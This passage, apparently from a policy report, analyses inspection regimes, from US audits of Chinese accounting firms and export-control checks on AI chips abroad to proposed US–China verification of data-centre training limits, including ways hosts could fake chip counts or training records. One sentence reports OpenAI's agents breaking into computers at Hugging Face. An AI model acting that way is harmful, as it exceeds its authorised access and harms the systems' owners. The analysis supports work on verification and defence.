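The CSRC presented the agreement as reciprocal. According to an official cited in CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022), each side's regulators can inspect the relevant firms in the other country under the "principle of equivalence". China Justice Observer's *China and U.S. Sign Audit Oversight Cooperation Agreement* (2022) calls this the principle of reciprocity. The PCAOB's two fact sheets mention only American inspections.

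No public record shows that China has inspected an American audit firm under the agreement. It would have few reasons to, because hardly any American companies list shares in Shanghai or Shenzhen. The right to inspect could still matter for Chinese groups with large American businesses. Haier's Shanghai-listed appliance company, for example, owns GE Appliances in Kentucky, and the parent's auditor presumably relies on some audit work done in the United States.

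If the CSRC described the text correctly, the United States and China each have a legal right of access, but in practice only the United States carries out inspections. The United States gave up very little by agreeing to this, just as it had when it let Russian monitors into commercial uranium plants. The Chinese authorities, who had objected to the inspections for years on grounds of sovereignty, got wording that made them easier to defend at home. Nobody outside the talks can say whether they would have signed without that wording, but the threat to 160 companies was surely the stronger reason.

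In September 2022, the Congressional Research Service raised the concern that China might use the language of mutual oversight to influence which firms American inspectors chose, or to delay the inspections. According to the PCAOB, China did neither that autumn.

### Inspections since 2022

The PCAOB reviews China's cooperation every year and can make a new finding at any time. In a statement carried by CCH, Gensler said that the December 2022 decision had reset the three-year count. Later that month, Congress shortened the count to two years, so China would now have less time to negotiate if it closed the files again.

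Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, reported a year later that the second round of fieldwork was complete. In *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*, Williams (2023) wrote that the firms inspected in the first two years audited 99 per cent, by market value, of the American-listed companies with auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. The inspectors read only a sample of the audits at a large firm with many listed clients, so they checked the audits of a smaller share of these companies.

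The access also led to penalties. Williams said that without it, investigators could not have obtained the documents and testimony for their case against Shandong Haoxin, a mainland firm. On her last day in office, the PCAOB permanently barred a small Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, and its only partner over audit work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies. The firm and the partner also agreed to pay $75,000, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*. These cases are better evidence of useful access than the number of visits, because a host that controlled what inspectors saw would have tried to protect its own firms.

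By 2026 American officials were less confident about their access. In February the new SEC chair, Paul Atkins, told a Senate committee that new members of the PCAOB would examine whether access to the auditors of Chinese companies was "robust". *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) describes the review as a response to suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement.

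In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that he was the first head of the board to visit the mainland to watch its inspections, which he did in Shanghai. On 14 October he met the chairman of the CSRC and a vice minister of finance in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents the trip as part of an effort to keep the 2022 agreement going.

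The chairman's visit is weak evidence of access, since any host would make sure it went smoothly, but its location is more informative. After the first inspections, National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms* said the system would depend in the long run on inspectors being able to visit the mainland. By 2026 they were working in Shanghai, so the limits that had worried the Congressional Research Service had at least loosened.

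The threat of delisting behind the agreement may be weakening for another reason. In July 2026 Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott asked the SEC to restrict Chinese military companies' access to American capital markets. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had added 65 names to its list of such companies in June. The lawmakers worried that investors' money might help modernise the Chinese army, a risk that audit inspections cannot rule out. A company that expects to lose its listing even if its auditor is inspected has no reason to ask Beijing to keep allowing inspections. China has also been steering its companies towards exchanges at home, and each move slightly reduces the harm that American delistings could do to China.

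### From company accounts to military secrets

In 2021 Chinese officials were still withholding the audits of state-owned companies, but by autumn 2022 American inspectors were reading some of them in Hong Kong. China's secrecy laws thus proved more flexible than its refusals had suggested. A host that says its law forbids disclosure may be describing a decision that its own officials can change. An inspecting state should therefore ask who can grant an exception before it concludes that commercial records are out of reach.

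Audit papers, however, are unusually easy to open to foreign inspectors. Auditors write them knowing that a regulator may read them, and the papers mostly explain figures that the company has already published. Some of the contents are sensitive, but they usually concern the previous year's business. KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers also wanted the inspections to succeed, because they needed to keep their American-listed clients. At a military base, inspectors deal only with people who work for the host state, not with a private firm that has its own reasons to cooperate.

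The "view only" procedure would also give much less protection at a weapons site. An inspector cannot memorise the identity numbers of ten thousand customers, so a ban on copying them protects most of their value. But he could easily remember the ratio of two kinds of plutonium, which Russia refused to reveal at Mayak, and some of an AI company's secrets may be equally short. In those cases the host has to prevent the inspector from seeing the secret at all and answer his question some other way.

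A bad result also has different consequences in audit inspections than in weapons inspections. When the PCAOB finds weak quality controls, it gives the firm a year to correct them before publishing the criticism, and in serious cases it can fine or bar the firm. China lost some prestige when seven of the first eight audits inspected proved deficient, but the result did not make the country easier to attack. A government that admits inspectors to a missile base has to consider that their findings could make it easier to attack, even if it has broken no rule.

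## American checks on chips in data centres abroad

American inspectors gained access to Chinese companies' audit files because the companies wanted American shareholders. Data centre operators in much of the world similarly want American AI chips, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls their export. BIS has used this control to ask operators in other countries for inventories, customer lists and sometimes entry for American officials. Those countries' governments get a supply of chips but no right to inspect data centres in the United States.

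### The programme for trusted data centres

In October 2024 BIS opened its validated end-user programme to data centres, having first tried it with Chinese companies in 2007. An approved data centre could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each sale. Data centres in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could not apply.

The rule (Federal Register, 2024) required an applicant to list its current and potential customers unless the law forbade it. The applicant also had to disclose dealings with companies on American blacklists and explain who could enter the building and log in to the machines. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State considered, among other things, whether the company would accept on-site reviews by American officials. BIS could make these reviews a condition of approval.

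An approved operator then had to report to BIS every January and July. The report covered the chips it held, when they had arrived and who had received them, how it was using its computing power, and what each customer was doing with its share. If an operator's inventory fell by 500 chips between two reports, BIS could ask where they had gone, and inspectors on a visit would have a specific question to investigate. Operators would probably have found the customer details the most awkward to provide, but these would show who benefits from the chips, which nobody can learn by counting them.

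The operator's government also had to give the United States assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. This partly corrected the mistake of 2007, when BIS had not first settled the terms of visits with the Chinese government. But the published rule did not require assurances about the entry of American officials, so BIS would presumably still have needed the host state's consent to each visit, or a broader promise than the one the rule described.

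BIS expected only about ten applications. In January 2025 it divided the programme into two kinds of authorisation as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that system, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. In November 2026 BIS abolished the data centre programme, though the general programme remains. It is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data centre, so the programme is better evidence of what American officials wanted to see than of what host states would accept.

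### What is public about the Gulf deals

The United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed in May 2025 to cooperate on AI. The first chip permits that followed covered only American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only data centres under approved American operators could run the chips. An American operator can partly replace an inspector, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can demand the operator's records and penalise it in the United States without sending anyone to Abu Dhabi.

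In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to two Gulf companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not explain them. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was "engaging" with the companies about the requirements and would monitor compliance, so some details may not have been settled.

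People familiar with the agreements told Bloomberg that they contained terms against diverting technology to foreign adversaries, but declined to describe the security conditions for the two companies (report carried by The Edge Singapore). The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called for the Commerce Department to publish those conditions. G42 says it will run the chips under its own security framework, which it describes as approved under the department's guidelines (AI Spectrum India, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*). There seems to be no public information on who checks this framework or whether American officials may enter the buildings to do so.

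The United States had enough leverage to set conditions on chip exports. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and the Commerce Department reportedly approved fewer, and only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. The United States used some of its leverage to obtain investment, which may have left it with less to obtain access to the data centres.

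BIS relaxed the terms for the UAE in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in the Federal Register, allows the country's government agencies and approved companies to receive advanced chips without a licence. BIS says it keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works closely with the local authorities, who monitor trade in sensitive goods.

Without a licence, BIS cannot attach conditions to individual sales, but it can still remove a company from the approved list. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* names G42 and its affiliate Core42 as the approved Emirati companies and notes that their status expires on 6 April 2027. They will have to apply again if they have not become American companies by then. Becoming American would give Washington more power over their records, but American officials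 would still need the UAE government's permission to inspect their data centres there.

### How to count chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how BIS or a private auditor could count the chips in a foreign data centre. Before the visit, the operator would send its export licence, its declaration of how it will use the chips, the chips' serial numbers, a map of the racks and records of the chips' arrival. It would also name the employees who will accompany the inspectors.

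Inspectors need these papers to know which chips they should find. BIS's own files are a poor substitute because they list exporters' past shipments, not what a building holds today. BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules do not require companies to keep inventories. Even with bad records, an inspector might notice that a building is far too small for the chips it supposedly contains.

The inspectors check their guides' credentials, pick serial numbers at random, find those chips in the racks and compare them with the operator's equipment database. Dummy equipment can fool inspectors who only count machines by eye, as American prosecutors alleged in a 2026 smuggling indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. The inspectors should also look for tampered labels and test whether the machines work. For stronger proof, they can verify a running chip's built-in secret cryptographic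 key, which is much harder to copy than a sticker. Checking keys takes longer, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for screening and keys for confirmation.

The inspectors take screenshots of the inventory and photographs that record the time and place. In their report, they list the chips they verified, any discrepancies and the operator's explanations, and recommend whether to investigate further. BIS can use the report when the operator's licence comes up for renewal.

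The sample can be small. Suppose a site should hold 35,000 chips, the number approved for G42, but the operator has secretly sold 1,000 of them. If the inspectors ask for 100 chips at random, the sample will include at least one of the missing chips about 19 times in 20. If the operator has sold only 100, the chance falls to about one in four. Like the canister openings at Votkinsk, the method catches large violations more reliably than small ones. It also depends on the inspectors recognising replicas.

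A chip count reveals less than most of the inspections in earlier cases, since inspectors look at labels, racks and inventory records, not at the work the machines are doing. But it takes a lot of labour, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve it for high-risk exports. They suggest that private auditors accredited by BIS could do much of the work, although no such accreditation exists yet. A host government might accept a private auditor more easily than a foreign official, but its own laws could restrict both.

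### Checking chips without entering

Avellar and Grunewald also describe several ways to check chips from outside. The costs and weaknesses in the table come from their account, and the last column is an assessment of what each method would require in the host state.

| Method | Cost | Main weakness | Demand on the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed video cameras | Less than repeated visits, plus equipment at each site | The operator might substitute an AI-generated feed | Permanent cameras inside server rooms |
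| Video tour directed by an auditor | Less than a visit, plus staff time on both sides | Also open to staging and false video | A live view of any rack the auditor chooses |
| Sending random chips to an American embassy | Secure storage and trained staff at the embassy | Replicas and swapped serial numbers | Removal of working chips at 24 to 48 hours' notice |
| Measuring signal delay | Under $1 million for software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | No information while chips are in transit or storage | A network connection through which chips answer outside messages |

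A fixed camera is harder to fake if it has its own cryptographic identity and is in view of another camera. On a video tour, the auditor can ask an employee, without warning, to hold up a code or open a particular server. Both methods save travel, but a host may object more to a camera that records all year than to an inspector who leaves after a day.

For the embassy check, BIS would pick serial numbers from a central register and tell the owners to send those chips to the embassy by an established courier within two days. Embassy staff would compare each chip with the records and return it. The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. Two days may be too long, since a courier could fly a chip from southern China to Kuala Lumpur in less time, although a smuggler would also have to get it through customs. Avellar and Grunewald would start with a few places where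 the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

They expect the embassy checks to cause little disruption, because data centres already replace broken chips. In one American study of 1,056 chips, about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. At a site with 35,000 chips, that would be about 160 replacements a year, so a request for 100 chips would increase the number by more than half. A request for ten would hardly be noticeable, but it would have only about a one-in-four chance of revealing that 1,000 chips were missing. Spare chips on loan from BIS would reduce the disruption.

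The signal method works because nothing travels faster than light. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip answers using its secret key, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away by cable, which rules out southern China.

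A slow answer proves much less, because the operator may have sent the signal by a roundabout route to hide the chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that private high-speed links could make a chip appear to be somewhere else, and that an adversary could falsify the result by taking over the server that takes the measurement. A data centre that keeps its machines off outside networks for security could not use the method. Still, the method is probably the least intrusive for a host state, since no foreign official or camera has to enter the building.

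Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location checks of this kind. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would make the Commerce Department require location verification for advanced chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. If it became law, a foreign buyer would in effect accept the check by buying the chip, and the United States would have less need to negotiate with the host state.

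### The rule of November 2026

Location checks do not catch a Chinese company that rents American chips in Malaysia and uses them over the internet, because the chips stay where they are supposed to be. Companies in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but for several years they seemed free to rent them abroad. BIS (2026) announced a rule against such rentals on 15 November 2026 and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect when it appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November. BIS is accepting comments until January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

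Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of computing power, measured as "total processing performance" (TPP). The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, and to subsidiaries of these companies anywhere. A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the number of bits in each operation. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips these companies have access to.

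National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 223 of its newer B300s, would exceed the limit. This is less than 1 per cent of the chips the United States approved for G42 alone. The older AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer more than twice as much computing power a year without a licence. An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing its Chinese business between sites, because BIS counts data centres that share their work as one.

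If a data centre starts renting more than the permitted amount of computing power to Chinese companies after the sale, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator must get a licence even if another company imported them. Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, as long as the seller or operator reports the arrangement.

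To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, the seller must get information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The presumption formally applies to the seller, but it hurts the data centre, because a careful seller will not ship chips to an operator that keeps its customers secret. BIS can thus obtain the information without sending anyone into the data centre.

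That information may be unreliable, because a seller earns money by accepting the customer's answers and a Chinese company can hide behind a subsidiary or a foreign partner. Avellar and Grunewald think that good software for tracing company ownership would catch many such cases before a sale, but it cannot monitor what happens later. They also suggest auditing how much computing power a provider supplies to each customer, which nobody yet does for export controls.

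BIS has also given itself more influence over some host governments. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned recipients are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS will consider how well a country enforces export controls and cooperates with American officials when deciding on licences. A government that blocks end-use checks could therefore find it harder to import chips. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a worse export control status.

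The same rule abolished BIS's data centre programme, with its on-site reviews and half-yearly reports. BIS can presumably still write similar conditions into individual licences. But the new system depends more on private companies questioning one another, perhaps because BIS has too few inspectors for anything else.

### Objections to the rule

American lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover the sale of computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control such services, which suggests that the agency once thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill.

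BIS's best answer is that the chips remain under American export rules after they leave the country. That argument is fairly strong when a seller knows, before shipping, who will use the chips. It is weaker when a foreign company has owned them for two years and takes on a new customer, because calling this a transfer stretches the usual meaning of the word.

BIS also maintains that a 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS reads the rule as having required a licence for chips sent to a third country if a Chinese company was to use more than half of the data centre's computing power from abroad. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centres "contestable". A company that relied on BIS's earlier advice has good reason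 to feel misled.

Host states have a different objection, based on sovereignty. Under the *Lotus* judgment, questionnaires and licence conditions are easier to defend than visits by officials. But these requirements can still make a company in Malaysia hand over information about its Malaysian customers to satisfy American officials, even if the company's only business in the United States is buying chips. If local privacy law forbids the disclosure, the company may have to choose between obeying that law and receiving more chips.

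The rule also applies only to exported chips, so, as National Law Review points out, it does not cover those inside the United States. A Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Johor might rent the same kind in Virginia, unless another American rule prevents it. Washington can argue that it has other ways to watch data centres at home, but a Malaysian operator would understandably suspect that the rule also helps its American competitors.

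Foreign governments have influenced these policies before. Morrison Foerster recalls that American allies, partners and the industry protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS stopped enforcing it. Malaysia has taken another approach. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the country's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia could offer the United States reliable figures in place of American visits and keep more control over what foreigners learn.

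### Whether buyers can go elsewhere

American leverage depends on buyers having no good alternative. AMD also makes advanced AI chips, but it is an American company under the same controls. The obvious foreign supplier is Huawei, whose Ascend chips China developed partly to replace American ones.

BIS has tried to make that choice risky too. In May 2025 it warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including the Ascend, anywhere in the world "risks violating" American export rules, because their design or production may have involved American technology without permission. A data centre that also wants Nvidia chips has more to lose by ignoring this warning than a buyer that has given up on American chips. G42 had already promised to give up its ties to Huawei, which cleared the way for a deal with an American company.

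The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their products made at foundries abroad, which could limit the supply of alternatives. But the more information and access the United States demands, the more attractive a somewhat slower chip becomes if its seller demands neither. China could offer such chips cheaply to win customers if it had enough left after supplying its own companies.

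A data centre can also keep using the chips it already has. Apart from legal penalties, the main American threat is to withhold the next delivery, which matters a lot to an operator that plans to expand or needs newer chips to compete. An operator with all the chips it needs could refuse an inspection more easily, at least until those chips were out of date.

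## Proposals for American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres

Data centre operators in Malaysia and the Gulf answer BIS's questions because they want more American chips. China can buy only older American chips and is developing its own, so the United States has much less to offer it. Researchers have worked out in some detail how American and Chinese inspectors could check each other's data centres, but the two governments have so far agreed only to talk.

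### The dialogue and the incident channel

At the first formal American and Chinese talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about uncontrolled AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But that November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

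Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites China's commerce ministry as saying that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the trade negotiations, would also lead the AI talks. They had held a first session by late September.

On 25 and 26 September, the two governments announced the dialogue and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House, following Trump's preference, calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or any other way for one government to check what the other reports.

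They also did not settle what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He notes that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents.

On 10 November, Bessent outlined plans to exchange views on testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the meeting.

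No public text gives either country a right to inspect the other's data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times).

The incident channel could still lead to demands for inspection. If a Chinese company's AI agent shut down an American hospital, Beijing could use the channel to say it was an accident, but Washington would have no independent way to confirm this. Letting a few American specialists read the agent's logs at the company's offices would be a much smaller concession than opening every large data centre.

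### Three proposals

The proposals differ mainly in how much they rely on inspectors entering the data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start at once by counting chips and installing cameras. Most of the other methods they considered needed years of research, but they think physical access can often make up for technology that has not yet been developed.

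*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent "layers" of verification. The first uses security features built into AI chips to record what the chips do. Two more use separate devices. One of these layers taps the cables between chips, and the other uses sensors to measure things like electricity use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies.

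The people-based methods are closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many employees a cheating state would need and how loyal they would be. The devices could give firmer evidence, but a state could probably get around them until researchers solve many problems.

If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation, six fully independent layers would catch it about 98 per cent of the time, and the three people-based layers alone about 88 per cent. The second figure is probably too high, because a state that frightens its engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

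The most intrusive plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs, the computations that produce a model's weights, above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

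| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules to check | Examples, including a limit on large training runs | Many possible rules on models, data and code | A ban on large training runs and some research |
| Scale | Possibly sites with only a few thousand chips | Thousands of chips used for months | Any group of more than 16 H100s or equivalent |
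| Inspectors' access | Visits to count chips and install cameras, with more access where technology falls short | Interviews with staff, plus devices that both sides have examined | Continuing physical access to chips at first, plus challenge inspections |

The 16-chip limit would allow a small company to cross the lower threshold of 10²² operations, at which a run needs approval, on machines that nobody was monitoring. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its peak, sixteen of them would reach that threshold in 18 days, though they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A stricter limit would catch the smaller run, but inspectors would then need access to many more offices and university laboratories.

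### Inspecting a declared data centre

Suppose American inspectors visit a Chinese data centre declared to hold 10,000 chips about as powerful as the H100. They want to know whether anyone has used it for a training run of more than 10²⁴ operations in the past month. The operator is a cloud company with thousands of customers, including a military research institute.

The inspectors begin with the chip inventory, which they can already check by picking serial numbers and finding the matching machines, much as BIS or a private auditor might do for exported chips. But in China the inventory might expose smuggled Nvidia chips or show how many chips Huawei can make, and an American company might want to hide a chip it has not yet announced. The host could cover labels and cabling irrelevant to the count, but it could not easily hide the type of chip, because inspectors need to know how powerful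 each one is. China would probably want a promise that BIS would not use the inventory to punish smugglers, and Congress might find that promise hard to accept.

The building plans help inspectors confirm that they have seen every hall. Ten thousand such chips, with their servers and cooling, use roughly 15 megawatts, so a 50-megawatt power supply would need an explanation. The same plans would show a saboteur which transformers to attack. The host could let inspectors read the plans on site but not copy them, as with the sensitive audit papers in Hong Kong. This is possible today, but it protects details better than the location of a large substation.

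Cameras can show whether chips leave between visits, but not what the chips are computing. They could also record employees' faces, passwords on screens, and the cabling that shows how the company makes thousands of chips work together. Pointing the cameras at doors and loading bays would avoid most of this, and inspectors could put seals on the racks. Both sides would also have to trust the equipment, since a camera with a network connection can carry other signals. Scher and Thiergart list cameras among the measures available immediately, at least for tracking chips.

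Workloads are the hardest thing to check. At the rate assumed above, the whole site could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in less than three days. Inspectors therefore need to account for nearly all of the chips' time, because 10 per cent of it over the month would be enough for one prohibited run.

In one method, the operator saves copies of a model's weights at intervals, along with the data and code used in training. The inspectors pick an interval at random, repeat that part of the training and check that it produces the next saved copy. If the operator divided a month's records into 1,000 segments and faked 50 of them, repeating 60 random segments would catch at least one fake about 95 per cent of the time. Before choosing segments, inspectors could collect a cryptographic fingerprint of the records, which would reveal almost nothing about their contents but let inspectors detect any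 later changes.

Fingerprinting uses ordinary technology, but methods for re-running the training are still being researched. An operator might design false data or code that passes the test. The re-run also has to happen on computers that hold the real weights, and neither country would put its weights on the other's machines. Baker and colleagues therefore want small computing clusters that both sides can guard and trust, but nobody has shown that the United States and China could build one together.

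Without such a cluster, inspectors might have to read the operator's code, and the operator could permanently lose its secrets. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 200 gigabytes and fit on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp. The host can already reduce the risk of theft by keeping the inspectors' phones and storage devices out of the building. Algorithms are harder to protect because an engineer might remember them.

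Sensors would expose less, but Scher and Thiergart expect that power use alone would rarely distinguish forbidden training from permitted work if a capable state was trying to deceive inspectors. They are more hopeful about limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. Chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text, while chips training a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data. If a group of 128 chips could send only one megabyte a second, it would need more than two days to send out 200 gigabytes once. The limit would make training a large model across separate groups very slow, and would also slow the theft of weights. It needs only minor changes to existing technology, but inspectors would have to check the cables.

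Such a limit might also help with the military customer. A hall completely closed to inspectors would be the obvious place for a violation. The operator could instead let inspectors seal the hall's outside connections and measure its power supply without learning what the institute was computing. That would limit what the hall could contribute to a large run elsewhere, but a prohibited run could still take place inside the hall if it had enough chips.

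Scher and Thiergart also discuss a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and compare the chip's memory with the work the operator had declared. In 2024 they thought one version could be ready within two years and added to existing chips. The following year, Baker and colleagues still listed suitable network taps and tamper-proof server enclosures among the things somebody needed to design or find.

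Staff interviews might reveal that a record was false or that a team had worked nights on an unrecorded project. They could also expose the host's algorithms or let inspectors recruit spies. An official in the room would guard against both risks, but might also keep an honest engineer quiet. Interviews need no new technology, but a Chinese engineer who revealed a violation to Americans would need very strong protection. Protecting whistleblowers against their own state is one of the problems Baker and colleagues examine.

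The inspectors then need to report whether the chips and the checked work matched the declaration, which parts they could not check, and how the operator explained any gaps. They do not need to name customers or describe code. A standard form and a joint review before departure could keep those details out of the report, and START inspectors used similar procedures. The host would still have to assume that the inspectors remembered more than they wrote down.

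Inspectors could confirm fairly soon that the declared chips were in the declared building. They could not yet reliably confirm what the chips had been used for without seeing information that the host has strong reasons to hide. Even a perfect inspection of a declared building would not reveal chips in an undeclared one, a problem that Baker and colleagues treat separately.

### Equal quotas and unequal exposure

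The United States has far more AI computing capacity than China, so the number of visits matters. In an invented example, country A has 100 large data centres with 10 million chips, country B has 40 with 2 million, and each visit goes to a different site.

| Rule | Visits to A | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten visits each | 10 (10% of sites) | 10 (25% of sites) |
| One visit for every 200,000 chips | 50 (50% of sites) | 10 (25% of sites) |
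| One visit for every four sites | 25 (25% of sites) | 10 (25% of sites) |

Equal quotas favour A, the country that resembles the United States. A could also hide a prohibited run on 5,000 chips in its accounts more easily than B could, because the run would use 0.05 per cent of A's chips, compared with 0.25 per cent of B's.

Quotas scaled to capacity correct this, perhaps too much, because inspectors would visit half of A's sites. Each government would also have a reason to understate its capacity. An American president would have to explain to Congress why Chinese inspectors could make five times as many visits as American inspectors. Quotas based on the number of sites look more balanced, but a government could influence them by combining or dividing data centres. Negotiators could combine the two measures by guaranteeing each side a minimum number of visits and adding more for large sites.

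A single visit may also expose the two countries unequally. American companies are generally thought to have the stronger models, so they have more to lose if an inspector steals weights or learns a training method, and Chinese inspectors would probably have more to gain from seeing how the best sites work. But China can already learn a lot about American data centres from planning applications, company accounts and the press, so American inspectors would probably learn more than Chinese inspectors about what exists in the other country.

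Inspectors with identical treaty rights could also get very different access in the two countries, because the American government has less power over data centre operators. Most large American data centres belong to private companies that can refuse entry, complain publicly or go to court. China has private operators too, but its government can put much more pressure on them to cooperate with inspectors or help deceive them.

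The two countries might begin by each opening one older commercial data centre that does no advanced AI training and has no military customers. This would resemble the American choice of the Magna plant, where the United States gave up relatively little by admitting inspectors. It would test the procedures for counting chips and resolving complaints, but not whether either side would open its more important sites. Scher and colleagues also propose phasing in their full agreement, and Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes.

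### Paying for access with chips

China could instead accept one-sided access in return for better American chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that checking how customers use exported chips might let the United States replace some of its sweeping export bans. American companies could sell more, and China would get computing power it could not otherwise buy. Inspectors would need to visit only the buildings that held those chips.

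The offer may appeal to China less than Washington expects. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, still the best Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, while China developed its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports his view that China was probably many years behind. If he is right, access to better chips than the H200 would be a real inducement, but it would also give China what American controls are meant to deny it.

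China has its own security objection. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A chip that reports its location and use to Americans would revive that suspicion, even if both governments had agreed to the reporting.

Inspections tied to imported chips would also miss prohibited training on Chinese chips. They might make sense as a condition of sale, but they could not by themselves verify a limit on all Chinese AI development. Other inducements, such as lower tariffs or looser rules on renting chips abroad, could close this gap if China opened all its large data centres in return. Any such inducement, including chip sales, would work only as long as China needed it.

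### Warrants and the American right of refusal

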